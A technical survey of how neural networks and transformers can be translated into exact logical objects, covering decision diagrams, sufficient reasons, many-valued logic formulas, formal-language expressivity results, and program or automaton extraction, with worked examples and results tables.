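A step neuron with n binary inputs has a truth table with 2^n rows. A decision diagram is usually much shorter. Like a decision tree, it tests one input at a time, but its branches can join up again. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a neuron that outputs 1 when

1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52.

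The simpler rule A + B − C ≥ 1 gives the same answer for all eight inputs, so A and B affect the answer only through their sum.

| A + B | Output if C = 0 | Output if C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

The branches for A = 1, B = 0 and for A = 0, B = 1 both reach the sum 1, so they join. When the sum is 0 or 2, the diagram does not need to test C. It therefore has four tests (one of A, two of B and one of C), while the full tree has seven.

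The saving grows with the number of inputs. If every weight is 1 or −1, the sum of the first i terms can take at most i + 1 values. A neuron with 256 inputs therefore needs at most 32,896 tests, although it has 2^256 possible input combinations. For other whole-number weights, the size of the diagram grows at most in proportion to n·W, where n is the number of inputs and W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. Decimal weights must first be scaled to whole numbers, so each extra digit of precision makes W ten times larger. With no limit on precision, compiling even one neuron is NP-hard.

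Shi and colleagues tested this on single neurons that distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s in images of 256 black or white pixels. The neurons were about 97.8% accurate with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. With five digits, all ten attempts to build the diagram ran out of memory. Rounding the weights can change some of a neuron's outputs, so the diagram is an exact translation of the rounded neuron, but not necessarily of the original trained one.

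### From neurons to a circuit that can count

The example network passes the number 2 between its neurons at (1, 1), so it needs a step version:

h1 = 1 if x1 + x2 ≥ 1

h2 = 1 if x1 + x2 ≥ 2

y = 1 if h1 − h2 ≥ 1

These neurons compute "x1 or x2", "x1 and x2", and "h1 and not h2". Connecting them as in the network gives the circuit

(x1 or x2) and not (x1 and x2).

The circuit "(x1 or x2) and not (x1 and x2)" matches the network on all four binary inputs and is easy to build once each neuron has its own diagram. Counting the inputs that make it true is not as easy, because its two halves depend on the same variables and their counts can't simply be multiplied. Each half is true for three inputs, which gives a product of nine, but the whole circuit is true for only two of the four inputs.

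In a tractable circuit, this kind of arithmetic works. According to Darwiche (2022), in *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits*, one can count the inputs that make a circuit true in a single pass if "not" applies only to input variables and the circuit has three further properties:

- **Decomposability:** the parts joined by an "and" share no variables.
- **Determinism:** for any input, at most one of the parts joined by an "or" is true.
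- **Smoothness:** the parts joined by an "or" mention the same variables.

The circuit "(x1 and not x2) or (not x1 and x2)" has all three. To count its satisfying assignments, replace each variable or negated variable with 1, multiply at every "and", and add at every "or". This gives 1·1 + 1·1 = 2.

Shi and colleagues compile the network's circuit into a sentential decision diagram (SDD), a tractable circuit in which each "or" joins several cases, exactly one of which applies. Their program goes through the original circuit gate by gate, combining the diagrams of each gate's inputs. Combining two diagrams of sizes s and t takes time proportional to s·t. The result may be larger than either, so a long series of combinations can take exponential time. Stricter rules for a circuit make more questions easy to answer, but usually make the circuit larger. However, the compilation only has to succeed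 once, and the resulting SDD can then be used to answer many questions.

### Questions about all 2^256 images

Shi and colleagues applied the method to small convolutional networks that distinguish two digits in 16 × 16 pixel images. In these networks, grids of 7 × 7 and 3 × 3 neurons feed a single output neuron. The researchers trained the networks with a smooth version of the step function, then replaced it with the exact step function before compiling. A network that separates 0s from 1s with 98.74% accuracy compiled to an SDD with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges.

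Two other networks had the same architecture and were both trained to separate 1s from 2s, but they started from different random weights. They had similar accuracy but differed in robustness, meaning the smallest number of pixels that must flip to change the answer.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the SDD | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness, all 2^256 images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
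| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

A mixed-integer program can find the robustness of one image by finding the nearest image with a different label, but finding the average over all images requires counting. Shi and colleagues start with the circuit for all images that the network labels "1". For each pixel, they make one copy of the circuit with the pixel set to 0 and another with it set to 1, then join all the copies with "and". The new circuit is true for the images that keep their label after any single flip. Repeating the step gives the images that keep their label after any two flips, then three, and counting the images at each stage gives the average. In the example network, every binary input has a single flip that changes its label, so the robustness is 1 everywhere.

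Almost all of the 2^256 images look like random noise, so the average over real digits matters more in practice. The first network is still ahead on that average, but by less.

The SDD for 0s and 1s also showed which pixels can change the output in only one direction, and which have no effect. One block of pixels near the middle had no effect because the output did not depend on the only neuron that took them as input.

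### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason for an answer is a minimal set of inputs whose current values guarantee the answer, whatever the other inputs are. "Minimal" means that leaving any input out of the set would lose the guarantee. Logicians call such a set a prime implicant. An answer can have several sufficient reasons of different sizes. If the rule is "x1, or both x2 and x3" and all three inputs are 1, then x1 is a sufficient reason by itself. The pair x2 and x3 is another, because together they guarantee the answer and neither does so alone. Only x1 is "minimum", meaning that no other sufficient reason has fewer inputs.

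At (0, 1), the example network outputs 1. Fixing only x1 = 0 does not guarantee this output, because the network outputs 0 at (0, 0), and fixing only x2 = 1 does not either, because it outputs 0 at (1, 1). The only sufficient reason is therefore both input values together, and the same is true at the other three corners. The neuron with inputs A, B and C has sufficient reasons that omit an input. At A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, any two of the three values guarantee its output.

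*Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) combines all the reasons for an answer into one formula, the "complete reason". For this neuron it is "at least two of A, B and not C". When inputs can take more than two values, reasons can also name ranges. One decision tree in the paper answers "yes" for a person aged 42 with a body mass index of 28. The reason is that the person is either at least 18 years old with an index of at least 27, or at least 40 with an index of at least 25.

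For one image of a 0, Shi and colleagues found a sufficient reason consisting of three white pixels. Their network classifies any image with those three pixels white as a 0, whatever the other 253 look like. When they kept the three pixels and drew a 1 with the rest, the network still classified the image as a 0. The three pixels correctly explain the network's output, and they show that it separates the two digits without having learned what a 0 looks like.

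### Reasons for larger networks

For larger networks, researchers compute reasons with a verifier instead of compiling the network. They usually let the pixels outside a reason change by at most some ε, so the guarantee is much weaker than one that lets those pixels take any values.

The basic method goes through the pixels one at a time, and the verifier checks whether the answer can change when the current pixel and all the pixels released so far vary within their limits. If the verifier proves that the answer cannot change, the method releases the current pixel. Otherwise the pixel stays in the reason. Checking each pixel separately would not be enough. For example, "x1 or x2" at (1, 1) stays 1 if either input changes alone, but becomes 0 if both change.

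If the verifier runs out of time, the pixel also stays, so the reason is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary. The largest network for which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) computes reasons has about 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters, and the verifier often runs out of time on it. For handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, the reasons contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average and took about four hours per image to compute. For colour photographs, they took seven hours. The verifier found no counterexample for any pixel that stayed, so it did not show that any of them was needed.

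De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban therefore propose letting undecided pixels change as well, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same digits, this found counterexamples for 207 pixels and left 249 undecided, taking 74 minutes per image. For one digit, the pixels with counterexamples outlined a recognisable change to its shape. But these counterexamples may also change undecided pixels, so they do not prove that the reason is minimal. According to the paper, provably minimal reasons remain difficult to compute for networks with more than tens of ReLUs or with many inputs.

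*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exact verifier with linear bounds similar to the relaxations used in mixed-integer programming. The bounds cover the combined effect of a whole set of pixels, so the method can release many at once. For a convolutional network that recognises traffic signs, it found reasons of 322 pixels on average in 7.4 seconds. An earlier program that uses an exact verifier took 185 seconds and returned 338 pixels. The earlier program's reasons were minimal, meaning that no pixel could be dropped from them, while FAME's were not guaranteed to be. FAME's could still be smaller because a minimal reason is not always the smallest one possible. Boumazouza and colleagues also computed reasons for a residual network that classifies colour photographs.

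*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts with a simplified version of the network, built so that any set of inputs sufficient to determine its prediction is also sufficient to determine the original network's. The method then restores detail step by step, shrinking the set until it is provably minimal for the original network.

### Truth values between 0 and 1

In Łukasiewicz logic, a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. Its basic operations are

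x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y)

x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1)

¬x = 1 − x

On binary inputs they are "or", "and" and "not". One can build the minimum of two values from them, since min(x, y) = ¬(¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ y. The usual symbol for this minimum is ∧. The example network then has the translation

(x1 ⊕ x2) ∧ (¬x1 ⊕ ¬x2),

which is exact on the whole unit square. With s = x1 + x2, the two halves are min(1, s) and min(1, 2 − s). The smaller of them is min(s, 2 − s), which is the network's output there.

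| Input (x1, x2) | x1 ⊕ x2 | ¬x1 ⊕ ¬x2 | Formula | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.7) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If "or" meant the larger of two values, the formula would not match the network, because it would give 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5), where the network outputs 1.

McNaughton's theorem states that a function from the unit cube to the interval [0, 1] has such a formula if and only if it is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces whose coefficients and constants are all integers. These conditions are necessary because the three operations only add, subtract and cut off values, starting from the variables and the constants 0 and 1. Fractions therefore never appear as coefficients. For instance, the function x/2 has no formula, because it equals 1/2 at x = 1, while every formula gives 0 or 1 when its variables are all 0 or 1. The converse,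 that every function meeting the conditions has a formula, is harder to prove.

ReLU networks with whole-number weights and biases meet these conditions if their inputs and outputs stay between 0 and 1. Trained networks rarely have whole-number weights, but extended versions of the logic cover other weights. Adding division by whole numbers covers all rational weights, and adding multiplication by any number between 0 and 1 covers all real weights.

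### Extracting a formula from the weights

*Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2024) gives a three-step method for turning a network into a formula. The method uses a clipped ReLU, σ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), because that function's outputs are valid truth values.

**Clipped ReLUs replace every ordinary ReLU.** For example, if a neuron's weighted sum t never exceeds 2, then ReLU(t) = σ(t) + σ(t − 1). In the example network, z1 becomes σ(s) + σ(s − 1) and z2 becomes σ(s − 1). The last neuron's sum, z1 − 2·z2, is then σ(s) − σ(s − 1).

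**Write each clipped neuron as a formula.** For a weighted sum f in which x1 has a positive whole-number weight, let g = f − x1. Then

σ(f) = (σ(g) ⊕ x1) ⊙ σ(g + 1).

Each use of this rule lowers one weight by 1, and we repeat it until only simple terms are left. For σ(x1 + x2 − 1), g is x2 − 1. Since σ(x2 − 1) = 0 and σ(x2) = x2, the formula is x1 ⊙ x2. In the same way, σ(x1 + x2) becomes x1 ⊕ x2, and a neuron that computes σ(p − q) becomes p ⊙ ¬q.

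**Substitute the formulas into one another.** Putting the first layer's formulas in place of p and q gives

(x1 ⊕ x2) ⊙ ¬(x1 ⊙ x2).

This has the same structure as the step network's circuit, "(x1 or x2) and not (x1 and x2)", but it is exact on the whole square, not just at its corners.

Formulas can become very long. The rule uses g twice, so a neuron whose weights have absolute values adding up to m may need a formula with up to 2^m − 1 occurrences of variables, or about a million for m = 20. Substitution lengthens the formula further. Zhang and Bölcskei study the chain of folds described earlier, in which each copy of the example network feeds the next. Every copy makes the formula four times as long, so ten copies, with 30 neurons in all, need 4^10 = 1,048,576 occurrences. If a single hidden layer computes the same function, the extracted formula's length grows doubly exponentially with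 the number of folds.

Most of this length is repetition. A circuit can compute a result once and send it to several gates, while a formula has to include it again each time it is used. In the circuit, each copy needs only four gates, so the chain of ten needs 40.

Zhang and Bölcskei also generated random formulas, built a deep network from each, and ran the extraction on the networks. The extracted formulas were almost exactly as long as the originals. However, these networks got their structure from formulas, and a trained network may have no such structure to recover.

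Fractional weights add to the length. If their common denominator is 1,000, the method splits each neuron into 1,000 neurons with whole-number weights and divides their outputs by 1,000. With multiplication by real numbers, σ(0.7·x1 − 2·x2) has the short formula

(0.7·x1) ⊙ ¬(x2 ⊕ x2).

It is exact, but it is hard to read as a statement in ordinary logic, where "x2 or x2" would just mean x2.

### Rewriting one network into another

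Very different networks can compute the same function. On the interval [0, 1], both

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

are equal to x, although one has two hidden layers and the other has one. Researchers already knew some changes to the weights that preserve the function, such as doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. Those changes work within a single layer, so they cannot turn one of these networks into the other.

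In Łukasiewicz logic, ReLU(1 − x) is ¬x for x in [0, 1], so the deeper network computes ¬¬x, which reduces to x in one step by the axiom ¬¬x = x. More generally, Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Neural Networks by Many-Valued Logic*, prove that if two networks with whole-number weights and biases compute the same function from the unit cube to [0, 1], one can translate the first into a formula, rewrite the formula with a finite number of axiom steps, and translate the result into the second.

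The proof relies on Chang's theorem that the axioms are enough to rewrite any formula as any other with the same truth values. Zhang and Bölcskei add translations in both directions between networks and formulas, which can reach every network in the class except those with trivial redundancies, such as neurons that never switch on. They also extend the result to fractional and real weights. The result guarantees that a series of rewrites exists, but gives no limit on the number of steps.

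More networks are equivalent if they only have to agree on binary inputs. Deriving these additional equivalences requires an extra axiom, x ⊕ x = x, which holds for 0 and 1 but fails for 0.5.

### Learning the circuit first

Learning a logic circuit from data and building the network from it avoids the difficulty of extraction. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) does this for functions of binary inputs. Its algorithm starts with a circuit that always outputs 0 and corrects it in stages. At each stage, it compares training examples that differ in one bit to find the bits that most influence the current errors. It then uses a standard logic-simplification program to find a short formula that predicts, from a few of those bits, where the circuit is wrong. Finally, it combines the formula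 with the circuit using an exclusive-or, which flips the circuit's output wherever the formula is true.

Small groups of ReLUs then replace the gates. If s is the sum of two bits, the replacements are

and: ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2)

or: ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)

exclusive-or: ReLU(ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1))

The last of these is the example network. The finished network has five layers after the input and matches the circuit on every binary input. Ghoukasian and Kratsios give its outputs no logical meaning on other inputs. Łukasiewicz logic could supply one, because for two inputs, these versions of "and" and "or" equal ⊙ and ⊕ on the whole unit square. After further training, the network may no longer match the circuit.

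The method was tested on random functions of 12 to 23 bits. It did best when the function depended on no more bits than one correction could use. With 15 bits, of which eight mattered, and 1,000 examples, the circuit was right on 99.3% of inputs, while an ordinary ReLU network of the same depth and hidden widths was right on 72.7%. With 20 bits and all 2^20 possible inputs as training examples, the circuit reached 91.8% and the ordinary network 100%. With 23 bits and 4,000 examples, the circuit was right on 60.7% of inputs, probably because too few pairs of examples differed in a single bit. In every case, the network translated from the circuit reproduced its outputs exactly, including its mistakes.

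Other researchers train networks that consist of logic gates from the start. In one common design, each neuron has two inputs and outputs a weighted mixture of the 16 possible two-input gates. Training needs smooth functions, so a polynomial replaces each gate. "And" becomes a·b, and exclusive-or becomes a + b − 2·a·b. The exclusive-or polynomial is the one that matched the example network at the corners of the square but not at its centre. After training, each neuron keeps only the gate with the largest weight.

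The result is already a circuit and needs no translation, but it can differ from the mixture of gates that training produced. For example, a neuron with a weight of 0.8 on exclusive-or and 0.2 on "or" outputs 0.2 at (1, 1), but outputs 0 once it keeps only exclusive-or. The circuit also isn't necessarily tractable, so counting questions may still require compiling it into a much larger one.

### Can anyone read a circuit with thousands of gates?

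Every gate in these circuits has an exact definition, but in an SDD with 5,900 nodes, most gates stand for combinations of pixels that match no familiar concept. Shi and colleagues used their SDD to compute things people can look at, such as a picture of the pixels that matter or the three pixels that determine an answer, rather than trying to interpret the circuit itself.

Using familiar gates makes a circuit only a little easier to understand. Ghoukasian and Kratsios use "and", "or" and exclusive-or because people use them in everyday language. They leave out "majority" partly because people are slower and less accurate at checking statements about "more than half". But their circuits can join up to 20 corrections with exclusive-or. Whether one correction changes the answer to 1 or to 0 then depends on all the others, so a reader cannot understand the circuit one part at a time.

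Sufficient reasons are easier to read because they concern one answer and mention only inputs, but they too must be short. A reason with three pixels is easy to take in, but one with 452 of the 784 pixels covers more than half the picture. A complete reason can be even longer because it combines all the sufficient reasons for an answer, and Darwiche's tutorial acknowledges that some are too complex for people to interpret.

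## Which logics, automata and programs match transformers?

The formulas and circuits of the previous section take a fixed number of inputs, while a transformer processes texts of many lengths. Researchers therefore match transformers with objects that also handle strings of any length, such as temporal logics, automata and small programming languages.

Some of these results match a class of transformers with a class of formulas. Every transformer in the class accepts exactly the same strings as some formula, and every formula accepts exactly the same strings as some transformer in the class. Other work takes one trained transformer and produces one program for it. A theorem about a class can hold even if no one has written down the formula for any trained transformer.

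In this field, a "language" is any set of strings, such as all strings with more a's than b's. A transformer recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others.

### A formula and the attention head that computes it

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proves the cleanest equivalence. Hard attention here means that each head copies a value from just one highest-scoring position. A language is star-free if it can be built from single symbols using "or", "not" and joining strings end to end, without an operator for "repeat any number of times". The strings ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free language because they are the strings that start with a, end with b, and contain neither aa nor bb. The strings that consist only of an even number of a's do not form a star-free language.

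Linear temporal logic defines the same languages. Its formulas describe a string as seen from one position. The formula "φ since ψ" is true at a position if ψ was true at some earlier position and φ has been true everywhere in between. For strings of a, b and #, take the formula

\# and (b since #)

and evaluate it at the last position. It accepts strings that end in # and have an earlier # with nothing but b's between the two.

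One attention head computes "b since #". It gives a score of 1 to every earlier position that does not hold a b, and 0 to the rest. It picks the rightmost position with the highest score, then copies a 1 if that position holds # and a 0 otherwise.

| String | Position the head picks | Value copied | Last symbol is # | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a#bb# | 2, a # | 1 | yes | yes |
| #abb# | 2, an a | 0 | yes | no |
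| a#bba | 2, a # | 1 | no | no |
| bb# | 2, a b | 0 | yes | no |

The feed-forward layer combines the two facts with ReLU(p + q − 1), which is the neuron z2 of the example network.

The translation also works from transformer to formula. Each head copies from only one position and there are finitely many symbols, so each layer can produce only finitely many vectors, however long the string. Formulas can then describe each possible vector. But one step of the proof rewrites every attention score to depend only on the position being attended to, which can make the resulting formula exponentially larger.

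The equivalence requires that no position attends to itself. Standard transformers let positions attend to themselves, and a hard-attention transformer that always allows this cannot distinguish ab from aab. The equivalence also requires that the model receive no position signals. With sine and cosine signals of rational frequency, these transformers can recognize more languages, including the set of even-length strings of a's. Yang and colleagues state that none of these results apply to softmax attention.

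The example network computes the exclusive-or of two bits. For longer strings, the corresponding language is parity, the set of strings with an odd number of 1s. No hard-attention transformer of this kind recognises parity. Chiang and Cholak built a softmax transformer that does, but transformers have failed to learn parity in experiments.

### Softmax attention can count, depending on the rounding

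If a softmax head gives every position the same score, it outputs an average, such as the fraction of symbols so far that are a's. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) introduced C-RASP, a programming language based on this ability. C-RASP is a variant of RASP, which Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to have the same basic operations as a transformer. A C-RASP program is a list of rules evaluated at every position. Rules can test the current symbol, combine truth values, count the positions so far at which a rule was true, and add or compare counts.

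Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, give a program for balanced brackets:

opens = number of "[" so far

closes = number of "]" so far

violation = (opens < closes)

balanced = (number of violations so far is 0) and (opens = closes)

| Rule | [ | ] | ] | [ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| closes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| violation | no | no | yes | no |
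| balanced | no | yes | no | no |

The string []][ has as many opening as closing brackets, but the program rejects it because of the violation at the third position.

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that programs whose counts are nested k deep recognise the same languages as transformers with k layers. The bracket program has depth 2 because it counts violations that depend on counts. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) adds that a transformer width of about twice the number of rules is enough.

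The transformers in this theorem round to fixed precision everywhere except inside attention, and this exception affects which logic they match. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) also studies softmax attention with "fixed precision", but takes all numbers, including those inside attention, from one finite set. Its transformers match a temporal logic whose only temporal operator is "at some earlier position". This logic is weaker than the one for hard attention and cannot compare counts. Rounding helps in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), which matches floating-point transformers with a logic and a class of automata. Its translation from logic to transformers relies on tiny numbers rounding to zero.

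A more generous assumption lets the number of bits grow in proportion to log n for a text of n tokens. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) shows that threshold circuits can simulate such a transformer. These circuits have "and", "or" and "not" gates, and also majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Each part of the transformer becomes a small circuit, and since the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit does not grow with the length of the text. The class TC⁰ contains the languages that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can recognise. The "uniform" version, which *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) uses, also requires a fast algorithm that answers questions about the circuit for any given text length.

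This is only an upper bound, since a threshold circuit may have no matching transformer. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) notes that, by this bound, these transformers cannot solve any problem proved to lie outside the class.

| Source | Attention | Arithmetic | Position signals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | hard, never to itself | real numbers | none | equals the star-free languages |
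| *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* | softmax, never to itself | one finite set of numbers | none | equals temporal logic with "earlier" only |
| *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* | softmax | fixed precision except inside attention | none | equals C-RASP |
| *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* | softmax | about log n bits | any that such circuits can compute | contained in TC⁰ |

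C-RASP can only compare counts linearly, which is not the limit of what softmax transformers can do in general. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) trained transformers to decide whether the number of a's, raised to a power k, is at least the number of b's. C-RASP cannot express this for k from 2 to 5, yet the models were right on about 99% of test strings. Recognising the language, however, would require being right on every string, not just on most of a sample.

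### Transformers built to become programs

In 2023, Friedman, Wettig and Chen proposed Transformer Programs, which are transformers restricted so that software can rewrite them as Python code. Each layer reads and writes named variables, each attention head applies one matching rule, and each feed-forward block is a lookup table. Each choice starts as a mixture of options, as in the logic-gate networks described earlier, and is gradually narrowed to one option during training.

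In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained such models on nine small tasks. They counted an answer as correct only if every part of it was right, and searched for counterexamples with a logic solver or by running every input up to a given length. They also tried to improve the models, mainly by adding training examples of the kinds the models had got wrong. The table gives results for five of the tasks, using the best models they selected.

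| Task | Parts right at first | Whole answers right at first | Whole answers right at the end | Counterexample at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often each value occurs | 100% | 100% | 100% | none up to 7 values |
| Count the values that share each frequency | 98.4% | 97.5% | 100% | none up to 7 values |
| Reverse a list | 99.96% | 99.8% | 99.8% | yes |
| Rank values by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% | 57.6% | yes |
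| Add two numbers | 75.1% | 2.7% | 76.3% | yes |

Reading the code fully explained one failure. The first counting program passed its whole test, but it output "six" when given seven 4s. It counted the 4s correctly but had no "seven" label, because no training example had that answer. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, five retrained networks were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of one to seven symbols drawn from a set of six.

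The ranking programs were much harder to understand. Each has over 2,000 lines of Python and 96 learned components. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but the first program returned 4, 4, 1. For second place, 3 led 4 by 15.89 to 15.80 until the program used a correct count of the 4s, which lowered the score of 3 by 8.58 and the score of 4 by only 1.45. Lee and colleagues could trace this error line by line, but did not recover the full ranking algorithm.

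The sharpening step can also make an accurate model much less accurate. At one point in training, a network for addition was right 90.5% of the time while it was still mixing options, but the program extracted from it was right only 14.2% of the time. The program describes the sharpened network, so it explains little about the one that performed well. *Weights to Code* (2026) proposes another architecture of this type, the Discrete Transformer.

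### Finding a program without a transformer

Jiang and colleagues search for a C-RASP program directly, without using a network. Their software starts with a random program, changes one rule at a time, and mostly keeps changes that reduce the number of misclassified strings. For each of 18 languages, it had 1,000 labelled strings of up to 100 symbols, with a fifth held out for testing. For 13 of the languages, it found a program that classified every string correctly.

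A second tool translates C-RASP into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and passes the result to a model checker, which proves properties of systems that change step by step. The tool can prove that two C-RASP programs agree on strings of every length, or return a string on which they differ. Jiang and colleagues used it to search for smaller versions of known programs. When a candidate differed from the original, they added the string the tool returned to the examples and searched again.

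| Language | Right on held-out strings | Time for search from examples | Time to find and prove a smaller program |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of one symbol than another | 100% | 6 s | 25 s |
| Equal runs of a's, b's and c's | 100% | 80 s | 131 s |
| Balanced brackets | 99.5% | 4 s | 69 s |
| Brackets nested at most 12 deep | 98.0% | 1 s | none within 300 s |

The second tool succeeded for 15 of the 18 languages, although the general problem is undecidable. For parity and other languages outside C-RASP, the search never exceeded 80% accuracy, even on its own examples.

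These proofs cover strings of any length, unlike the exhaustive checks of Transformer Programs, but they are about a program that was not derived from a network's weights. A trained transformer could label the examples, but a program that matches every label might still differ from the transformer on other strings.

### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) starts from the trained weights of small GPT-2-style models. In these models, the input at each position is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. An attention score multiplies two such sums, so it splits into four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The translation gives each part its own line of code, with a matrix whose rows and columns stand for tokens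 or positions instead of hidden dimensions. It then treats later layers the same way.

The resulting program has exactly the same outputs as the model if the normalisation layers act as linear functions. Real ones do not, so the theorem applies exactly only to a modified model. The program is also exponentially large. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, a one-layer model produced a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model produced one of 16,201,616 lines.

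Huang and colleagues then delete every part that has little effect on the predictions and try to replace the remaining matrices with simple rules such as "same token". Both programs shrink to the same three lines, which average the tokens seen so far and use the frequencies to choose the answer. Huang and colleagues count the method as successful if the short program makes all the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of sampled inputs. The short program is therefore an approximation of the exact one, which is too long to read.

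Huang and colleagues could decompile only models that generalised to longer strings. They trained the models on strings of fewer than 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. Decompilation worked on models that passed this test for all eight algorithmic tasks where such models existed, and for 9 of 14 formal languages. The program for copying a string without repeated tokens finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that followed it. Researchers had already found attention heads that do this in real language models.

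Nobody has decompiled a whole language model in this way. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had one language model write Python programs that imitate single attention heads in others. The best programs overlapped with the real attention patterns by 69% on average in GPT-2 and 79% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16% in the best case. But in TinyLlama, deleting the same heads did about as little harm until roughly a quarter were gone, so some of the replaced heads barely mattered.

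### Attention as a weighted automaton

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighted automata as a different target. A weighted automaton keeps a fixed-length list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix for each symbol it reads, and outputs a weighted sum of the final list. Software can minimise such automata and test whether two are equivalent. The reduction covers one attention layer, without feed-forward or normalisation layers. It first rewrites attention as a recurrence, a calculation that reads one token at a time.

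Fix the query, the vector that the last token uses to score the others. Let si be the score of token i and vi its value. The recurrence keeps g, the logarithm of the total weight so far, and f, the weighted average so far. With σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), each new token updates them to

new g = log(e^g + e^(si))

new f = σ(si − g)·vi + σ(g − si)·f

Suppose the scores are 0 and log 3, so the weights are 1 and 3, and the values are 10 and 2. Attention outputs (1·10 + 3·2)/4 = 4. The recurrence starts with g = 0 and f = 10. Since σ(log 3) = 3/4, the second token gives f = 0.75·2 + 0.25·10 = 4, which matches attention. The paper then divides f by e^g = 4 and gets 1. This division is a mistake because f is already an average. Without it, the recurrence is exact in real arithmetic.

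But the recurrence is exact for only one query. When the next token arrives, its query changes all the earlier scores, and the recurrence has to start again. A single recurrent network could avoid restarting by running a separate copy of the recurrence for every token in the vocabulary and using the copy that matches the last token. This works only because the model in the paper has one layer and no position signals.

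The step from the recurrence to an automaton is an approximation. It uses a table with a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending, where each entry is the model's output for the two joined together. A weighted automaton with finitely many states can compute the model exactly only if this table has finite rank. The table has infinite rank even for a simple attention head that scores all positions equally and outputs the fraction of a's. For m a's followed by n b's, the entry is m/(m + n), and these entries form a matrix of full rank at every size. So no finite weighted automaton computes this head exactly for strings of all lengths.

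Agarwal and colleagues cut the table off at a maximum length and keep only its strongest components. They have not tried the method on a real transformer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table already needs 2.5 billion rows to cover beginnings of up to two tokens.

The paper also proposes a statistical test of whether a model's outputs follow the same distribution as a known automaton. The test ignores strings longer than a cut-off, and the formula for the cut-off is also wrong. Suppose an automaton continues with probability 0.99 after each symbol, and the cut-off should leave out less than 1% of the probability. The formula gives a cut-off of one symbol, but 98% of the strings are longer than that. The correct cut-off is 458 symbols. The error arises because the formula uses log(1 − ρ), where ρ is 0.99 in this example, but the tail shrinks at a rate given by log ρ.

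### Language-model output as a Markov chain

A whole language model can be translated exactly into a finite Markov chain, but the chain has too many states to be useful as it stands. A Markov chain moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) points out that a model that sees at most K tokens is a Markov chain if each state is the entire content of the context window. With a vocabulary of T tokens, there are about T^K states, or roughly 10^4814 for GPT-2. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) argues that far fewer contexts make sense as language, but its estimate of their number still grows exponentially with K.

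*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) builds a small part of this chain. It fixes one prompt and the number of new tokens, L. At each step it keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to α or there are k of them, and it sends the remaining probability to a dead-end state. A model checker then calculates exact probabilities in this reduced chain, such as the probability that the text at some point leans towards male terms.

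| Prompt | Model | α, k, L | States | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The player won because" | Mistral-7B | 0.8, 15, 5 | 255,085 | leans male | 0.0365 |
| "The player won because" | Mistral-7B | 0.8, 15, 5 | 260,351 | leans female | 0.0030 |
| "The player won because" | Gemma-7B | 0.8, 15, 5 | 94 | leans male | 0 |
| "Lolita, light of my life," | Gemma-2B | 0.9, 5, 5 | 1,843 | close to the novel's text | 0.06 |
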